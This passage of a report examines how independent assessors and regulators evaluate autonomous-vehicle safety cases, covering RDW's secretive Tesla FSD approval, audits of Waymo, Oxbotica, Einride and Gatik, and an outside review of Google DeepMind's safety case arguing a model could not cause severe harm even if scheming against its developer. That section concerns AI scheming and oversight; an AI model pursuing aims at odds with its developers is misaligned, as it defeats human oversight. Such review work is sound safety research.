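RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define "relevant". Even if there were no incidents at all, the distance is short for judging the death rate. At the rate Waymo uses for human drivers in American cities, one would expect about 0.2 deaths over 24 million km, so a system several times as deadly as an ordinary driver could easily have had none. Drivers were also supervising the system, and the figure doesn't show how often they had to intervene.

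RDW says it must protect manufacturer-specific information and that it decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany and Norway, gave Reuters similar reasons for releasing nothing. They have reason for concern, because a company that expects its documents to become public may hand over fewer of them. In April 2025, a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a particular document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until the matter was clarified.

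Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor who has helped write European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of the testing and the car's performance couldn't be public. RDW did not explain how publishing them would reveal anything commercially sensitive. The European Transport Safety Council, an advocacy group, sent RDW nine questions a few days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence that the driver monitoring works. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had dealt with American investigations into the system, including one into ignored red lights.

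The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the results of RDW's own tests. How often the car failed to stop at a red light on a public road is not a trade secret, although the design of Tesla's neural network plausibly is. RDW also had more leverage than its emails suggest, because Tesla could not sell the feature in Europe without an approval. That leverage was limited, since a manufacturer unhappy with one member state's authority can look for another. A common EU rule on what authorities must publish would remove that option.

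The secrecy also leaves Tesla's own figures unchallenged. Its dashboard reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with the system in use than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, so the difference may only reflect drivers using the system in easier conditions. Norway's road authority has seen data from the Dutch assessment and told drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than that data does. Because the organisation best placed to correct this impression won't do so, people who rely on the public evidence are likely to overestimate the system's safety.

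An assessor would have further questions about the European part of the dashboard. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system's performance in 793,000 miles across eight countries. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to one such collision every 264,000 miles, and Tesla's own engineering drivers were at the wheel. In roundabout tests, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 attempts, which leaves about 77 failures. Tesla classed none of these as safety-critical, but an assessor would probably learn more from the recordings of them than from all the passes.

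#### Who paid, and who tested

Emails obtained by Reuters also show how an applicant can try to influence the rigour of an assessment. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that European carmakers pay the regulator's costs. When RDW billed Tesla €365,000 for five months of work, Tesla called the bill extremely high and said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the agency might "adjust or reduce the required effort". Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, and RDW offered to watch part of the tests remotely.

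Inviting the applicant to propose less work is harder to defend than querying an invoice, which any client may do, or remote witnessing, which can be adequate. *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the emails had concerns about RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with manufacturers is routine and does not compromise the independence or thoroughness of its work. The emails don't show that the final assessment was wrong, but outsiders can't confirm that it was right because RDW keeps it secret.

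RDW was both assessor and authority here, so the three-party model did not apply. With a separate assessor, RDW could have noticed if Tesla was wearing the assessor down. But separation alone would not have removed the financial pressure, because a technical service that depends on carmakers' fees could face the same complaint about its bill.

#### How far one assessment travels

Claims Journal reports that other countries' regulators have relied heavily on the work of RDW, the Dutch regulator. By late November, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, including Italy, the most populous of them. If RDW overlooked something, those regulators have probably all overlooked it too.

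Some authorities have still reached their own conclusions. France's transport minister said in July that the country would not approve the system in its current form because of concerns about speeding and driver monitoring. Mannes and Roy reported in June, in *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*, that a Swedish transport authority had recommended voting against it. Tesla responded to the speeding concerns by saying that in 708 European samples where the car exceeded the detected limit, it nearly always drove no faster than the typical car around it. Both positions make sense. Keeping up with traffic can avoid dangerous overtaking, but a speeding car injures a pedestrian just as badly when the cars around it are speeding too.

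Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee meeting planned for early December moved to the 15th, after two earlier meetings without a vote. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a vote at that meeting as possible but not certain. The Dutch minister has declined to review the original approval, according to Dutch News' *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

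The approval comes with closer monitoring. RDW has raised the required reporting from once a year to once a month for now, and can investigate or impose measures on Tesla. It is less clear who will analyse problems in other countries. According to ETSC, a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would do this for countries that adopt its approval, and RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities and discuss the situation. The shuttle town should get a firmer answer before relying on another authority's assessment.

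American regulators also withhold safety information from the public. The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live freeway lanes with a driver-assistance system engaged. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both Tesla drivers died. The public versions of the crash reports omit the narrative, the software version and whether the road was inside the approved operating area. Federal officials also sent Tesla 21 questions about its Cybercab, a new robotaxi, but the public version of the company's answers contained no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. By contrast, the recall reports on Waymo's school-bus fault included dates, vehicle numbers and an explanation of the cause. The American public may therefore learn very little about a fault until there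 is a recall.

An authority could publish much more without revealing how a system works. The four-level ratings that de Gelder and Op den Camp designed to protect applicants' secrets from the assessor would also work as a public summary. For the shuttles, the summary could list every test with its rating, the software release, the conditions of approval, the findings still open, and who paid the assessor. Assessors might write more blandly if they know the public will read their findings, so it seems a reasonable compromise to publish the ratings and open findings but keep the full report between the assessor, the operator and the authority.

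### When the council has to decide

Even a fully published safety case is of little use to someone who can't judge it, and a local authority may have to make part of the decision. In London, the government grants permits for driverless passenger services but needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) describes this as TfL's only chance to have a say and calls for the power to license these services to be transferred to TfL. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. In October, TfL had not yet said when it would publish its guidance on consent.

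TfL is a large organisation with its own engineers, but the council in the shuttle town might have only one transport officer, who has never read a safety case. If that officer receives 600 pages about machine learning, the council may refuse consent out of caution or give it because the national government seems satisfied. Neither decision would depend much on whether the shuttles are safe on the market street.

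The council could ask the assessor for a few pages in plain language that list every assumption the safety case makes about the town, who has to keep it true, and what happens if it is false. The council wouldn't need to evaluate the pedestrian detector itself. From the list, the transport officer could see that the shuttles depend on delivery vans parking inside the marked bays, and would know better than any assessor how often they do. The officer might also notice that the list leaves out the carnival.

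Several councils could share an adviser for the technical part, since they will have much the same questions. The adviser shouldn't come from the operator's assessment team, whose members would be defending their own report. The council should also ask to hear from the assessor without the operator in the room, and to see any findings that the operator has overruled. If the operator refuses, the council has learned something important about the safety case.

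## What published assessments of autonomous systems examined and found

Before relying on an assessor, the council could look at what earlier assessments covered. Several developers have announced assessments, but most of the announcements come from the company being assessed and leave out the assessor's report. An "independent audit" can be anything from a check on office procedures to a search for flaws in the whole safety argument, so readers need to know its scope to interpret the result.

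### Oxbotica's road trials in Britain

BSI, the UK's national standards body, has a specification for trials of automated vehicles called PAS 1881, which came into effect in February 2020. Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, was the first company whose safety case BSI assessed against it.

BSI's assessment of Oxbotica's trials was voluntary and took place in two stages over six months. According to Oxbotica, it covered the whole safety case. BSI reviewed the documents, visited the company's premises and finished at a live trial in Birmingham, part of a multi-city demonstration called Project Endeavour. TRL, a transport research company, took part as an independent observer and expert assessor. BSI found that the trials conformed to PAS 1881 and the government's code of practice. Oxbotica announced this in a short news item that doesn't list individual findings.

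BSI's *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), the text of PAS 1881, deals with operational safety, which concerns the route, the safety driver, the passengers and other road users. It excludes system safety, meaning whether the vehicle's hardware and software are safe, and relies on other people's assessments of that, so even the whole safety case covers less than a passenger might think. The safety case must summarise those assessments and state who the assessors were, how competent they were and how independent of the trial. If the software uses machine learning, the safety case must also show that the training data represent the operating domain.

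An assessor applying PAS 1881 to the shuttles would look closely at the market street and the emergency plan, but could accept a summary of someone else's work on the emergency braking. Accepting a summary seems reasonable for a trial with a safety driver, since the safety case has to show that the driver has enough time to diagnose a fault and respond. The shuttles have nobody on board to take over, so their assessor needs much stronger evidence about the software. BSI also warns that road authorities and others may still reject a safety case that complies with PAS 1881.

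TRL was not independent in the sense that Koopman's definition requires, because it was a partner in Project Endeavour and so had an interest in the project's success. The technical author of PAS 1881 also worked at TRL, and Oxbotica sat on the specification's steering group, though that group also included Transport for London and a consumer network. The panel behind UL 4600 had similar overlaps.

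### TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo

In November 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing two Waymo programmes, one for managing its safety case and one for providing remote assistance to its cars.

Waymo says the auditors reviewed its policies for the safety case programme, from how staff write claims and identify evidence to how they manage the whole process, and interviewed employees to check that they applied the policies consistently. The auditors concluded that the programme followed all the guidance in the AVSC best practice and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of documented argument. They also examined training and working practices for remote assistance and found that these followed another AVSC best practice.

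These were audits in the strict sense. They checked whether a process conformed to requirements, which does not show that the vehicle is safe. The shuttle developer could pass such an audit because two engineers had signed every test report, even if every test used a dummy on dry asphalt.

Waymo itself judges whether its driving system is safe. Waymo (2025) describes twelve criteria for deciding whether the system is ready to deploy, covering areas such as performance in the place of use, known risks and monitoring for new ones. The audit announcement doesn't suggest that TÜV SÜD applied those criteria to a software release or reached its own conclusion about one.

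In the month of the announcement, Waymo was installing the fix for its school-bus fault. In December, the San Francisco power cut overloaded its remote assistants. Neither event proves that the audits were wrong. A company can follow good procedures and still release a fault, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the auditors considered a surge in requests for remote assistance.

An audit is also only as demanding as the document it checks against. AVSC published its best practice on safety cases in October 2025, so TÜV SÜD probably did some of its work before the final text was available. For remote assistance, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that no federal standard limits the delay between a vehicle and an assistant, and that companies seem to choose their own limits. The senator's staff also objected that Waymo's overseas assistants need only a local driving licence,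 not an American one. A favourable audit against an industry guideline doesn't settle whether the type of licence matters for safety.

TÜV SÜD had gone a little further in an earlier review of Waymo's work with police, fire and ambulance crews. Waymo says the reviewers took part in closed-course tests, which confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and deal with accident scenes. A car can recognise an officer in plain view on a test course and still make a mistake when it loses sight of one on the road, so Waymo's November 2026 recall over junctions where officers direct traffic by hand doesn't contradict that result.

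Waymo itself wrote the public account of all this work. It includes approving remarks from a TÜV SÜD director, but no audit report, list of weaknesses or description of any changes Waymo made as a result.

### Other developers and their assessors

Several assessments in 2026 also focused on how companies manage safety. Mobileye (2026), which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing its processes, policies and safety responsibilities at several locations. In March, TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system as conforming to EU requirements. TÜV Rheinland (2026), a separate testing company, announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers management processes at a development centre of the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng.

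Assessing management does not replace checking the vehicle, but it is useful across software releases. A sound way of evaluating changes helps with every release, whereas a test of one release provides little evidence about the next. The Swedish freight company Einride has engaged TÜV SÜD for a management review, which will include how Einride evaluates updates, according to CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes*.

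Some assessors have looked at how vehicles drive. At a conference in June 2026, the TÜV Association presented the results of a test in which a vehicle called Edgar drove itself through Berlin traffic, according to All About Industries. A drive like this can reveal poor decisions that no review of procedures would find, but it can't show much about rare dangers.

#### Einride's trucks in Sweden

RISE, a Swedish research institute and certification body, assessed Einride's vehicles, which have no driver's cab. According to Einride's *Independently assessing the Safety Case for our Autonomous Trucks*, the assessment covered the safety case, functional safety, cybersecurity and the organisation. RISE reported "satisfactory safety" for the intended design and operating domain, and the result went to the Swedish Transport Agency.

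The Einride assessment report is more useful than a certificate for a management process because it covers a particular design in a stated operating domain, and an authority received it. But the public can't read the report, and Einride doesn't describe the operating domain in its announcement, so readers can't tell whether "satisfactory" applies to a quiet road between two warehouses or to a town centre.

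RISE has published an account too, which is unusual for an assessor. In spring 2025, Einride needed an independent review to get approval for trials on public roads. RISE examined the control system, including its ability to detect obstacles, and the agency approved the trials after receiving the report. Einride's head of safety oversight says the company has based four national licence applications and most of its safety case on that review.

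That reverses the usual order, in which the developer makes the argument and the assessor tests it. If RISE assesses a later version of the safety case, it will partly be judging its own earlier work. The two organisations have also done joint research, and RISE reviewed an early Einride design in 2019. RISE says it can point out requirements but cannot tell a company how to solve a problem, the same limit the ISA Working Group sets. A regulator in one of the other countries should still ask which parts of the safety case someone other than RISE has checked.

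#### Gatik's changing announcement

Gatik runs driverless trucks between warehouses and shops in the United States. In October 2024, it promised to run them only with a human on board until third parties had independently validated its whole safety framework, which has more than 700 parts. Gatik's *Setting a New Standard for Safe, Scalable Driverless Operations* (2024) names Edge Case as the firm helping to build the framework and TÜV SÜD as the assessor. Using separate firms for these roles follows Koopman's rule for consultants.

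In April 2025, Gatik announced the first results and then replaced the announcement. A surviving copy of the original says that TÜV SÜD had validated the safety case phase and found "substantial rigor and compliance" (Gatik, 2025). The corrected version drops that finding and describes a review of the company's approach as "a preliminary assessment" and a "progress checkpoint" (Gatik, 2025). It doesn't explain who wanted the changes.

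*Gatik gets independent safety assessment from TUV SUD for autonomous logistics* (Demaitre, 2025) still has the stronger wording used before the correction. Six days after the first announcement, Gatik called the same preliminary review a "flawless progress report" in *Moving at the Speed of Safety* (2025). A council that read only the headline would think the assessor had examined a finished safety case and found no faults.

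Gatik began driverless service in mid-2025. Gatik (2026) says this followed an independent review of "critical components" of the framework, but such a review appears to fall short of the promise to validate the whole framework. The company also reports 60,000 driverless orders without incident, but only a little over 10,000 driverless miles. By the rule of three, 10,000 miles without an incident is compatible with a rate as high as one incident every 3,300 miles.

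Torc says Edge Case will first assess the framework of the safety case for its trucks and the criteria for sufficient evidence, and later the completed safety case. This sequence is more cautious because settling the criteria early makes it harder to lower them once the results are in.

### The outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In April 2026, outside reviewers published an assessment of a safety case that Google DeepMind had released for an AI model. The company had argued that the model could not cause severe harm in a particular deployment, even if the model's aims differed from the company's. The reviewers wanted to find out what an external review could achieve, and were not hired to approve the safety case. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the authors' confirmation bias.

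*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had the published safety case and related public documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with them.

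The review team used a method called Assurance 2.0. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and logic, built a model of the system, and worked out how the system could cause harm. Some members weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples to the premises. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases. Robin Bloomfield, one of the method's developers, helped write the review, so its favourable view of the method is not independent.

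#### What the reviewers found

The reviewers couldn't tell what decision the safety case was for. DeepMind might have used it to decide whether to deploy the model, or might have intended it as research. Read literally, the main claim ruled out severe harm of any kind, but the supporting argument dealt mainly with harm from a model with the wrong aims, so it was also unclear whether the safety case covered harm from unintentional errors or from people misusing the model.

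DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to define it themselves. Drawing on law and official guidance, they defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The shuttle operator would create the same problem if it claimed that its service causes no "serious" injuries without saying whether a broken wrist counts.

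A description of the system was also missing, so the reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. Nor could they tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. Without knowing this, nobody could judge how strong the evidence needed to be, because a mistake in a research team's experiment has very different consequences from one in the software for Android phones.

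One important premise was that people under a company's ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind said threat modelling and examples supported this, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

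The CrowdStrike example refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, but it would then have to narrow the premise and explain what protects against accidents.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on those tests, but only weak support to broader claims about deployment. Two reviewers used Assurance 2.0's formal approach to weighing evidence. They found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful.

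One of the counter-cases was that tests of a product can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation and its processes. The Waymo audits had the opposite gap, since they covered processes but not whether the cars were safe. The shuttle assessor needs both kinds of evidence.

The review doesn't show that the model was unsafe. The reviewers didn't test it, and DeepMind may have documents that the published paper left out. They also judged the paper by the standards for a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one. If the paper was only research, many of the omissions are easier to excuse. The reviewers praised its clear structure and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

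#### Advice to other reviewers

The most practical advice is that reviewers should list the ways the system could cause harm, and decide which parts of the argument are weakest, before reading the developer's views on either. They should also work alone before meeting as a group, so that the first person to speak doesn't determine what everyone looks for.

Together, the six sets of notes from that initial reading already contained many of the problems that the later analysis developed, and people with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of them. When the team went back to the notes at the end, it also found several significant points that nobody had followed up. A shuttle assessor could therefore ask three experienced people to spend a day each with the safety case before planning the detailed work, and later check the final report against their notes.

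The reviewers spent much of their time filling gaps in the safety case, for example by building the missing model of the system. If they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information. A paid assessor would usually do better to take that approach.

The reviewers also recommend asking when a safety case expires and what would invalidate it. DeepMind extended its argument to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this limit to anything measurable. When a developer has to keep evidence confidential, the reviewers want the developer to say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

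### Access, depth and publication

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | What they examined | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxbotica, by BSI | Documents, company sites and a live trial | Operational safety, with summaries of system safety | A company news item |
| Waymo, by TÜV SÜD | Policies, staff and remote assistance work | Whether processes followed guidance and staff applied them | The company's announcement |
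| Mobileye, by TÜV SÜD | Processes at several locations | Conformity of the safety management system | A company article |
| Einride, by RISE | Safety evidence and company processes | A vehicle design in its operating domain | Accounts by both parties |
| Gatik, by TÜV SÜD | Not stated in detail | The approach to the safety case, as a preliminary check | Company announcements, one of them corrected |
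| Google DeepMind, by outside reviewers | Published documents | The argument, its premises and the evidence | The safety case and the full review |

The team with the least access published the most probing criticism, which it could do because DeepMind had published its safety case. Readers can therefore also check whether the criticism is fair. TÜV SÜD could interview Waymo's staff and read its internal policies, and it may well have raised difficult questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

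An assessment's duration is a poor guide to its depth, because six months could mean a large team working full-time or two people making occasional visits. Only the DeepMind reviewers report how much work they did, which was four person-months for one round of comments on a published paper. Assessing the shuttle safety case would presumably take considerably more work, since it has hundreds of linked documents and the assessors would also need to visit the town.

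For the shuttles, the council should ask for the kind of access TÜV SÜD had, a verdict like RISE's on a stated design and operating domain, and reasons that outsiders can examine, as in the DeepMind review. None of the six assessments in the table publicly offers all three.

### Whether assessments reduce accidents

These accounts don't show whether assessment prevents accidents, because none compares accident rates with and without it. Waymo's good injury record can't be credited to the 2025 audits, since IIHS had already found far fewer injury crashes in data from 2021 to 2024. Nor do the incidents after the audits show that the audits failed, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without them.

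Comparing assessed and unassessed systems fairly would be difficult. Developers who volunteer for an assessment may already be more careful than those who don't, and where the law requires one, there is no unassessed group. Serious accidents are also rare. Suppose that unassessed shuttle services seriously injure one person per 10 million km and that assessment halves this rate. Researchers would need about 450 million km of driving in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would have to follow more than 400 services in each group for a year.

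It would be easier to study what changes as a result of assessors' findings. In their announcements, Oxbotica, Waymo, Mobileye, Einride and Gatik don't name any change to a vehicle that resulted from an assessor's finding. There may have been many, and publishing them would be better evidence of an assessment's value than a certificate. If the shuttle operator slows its vehicles on the wet cobbles because of a finding, researchers can measure how much sooner the shuttles stop, even though they can't count the pedestrians who would otherwise have been hit.
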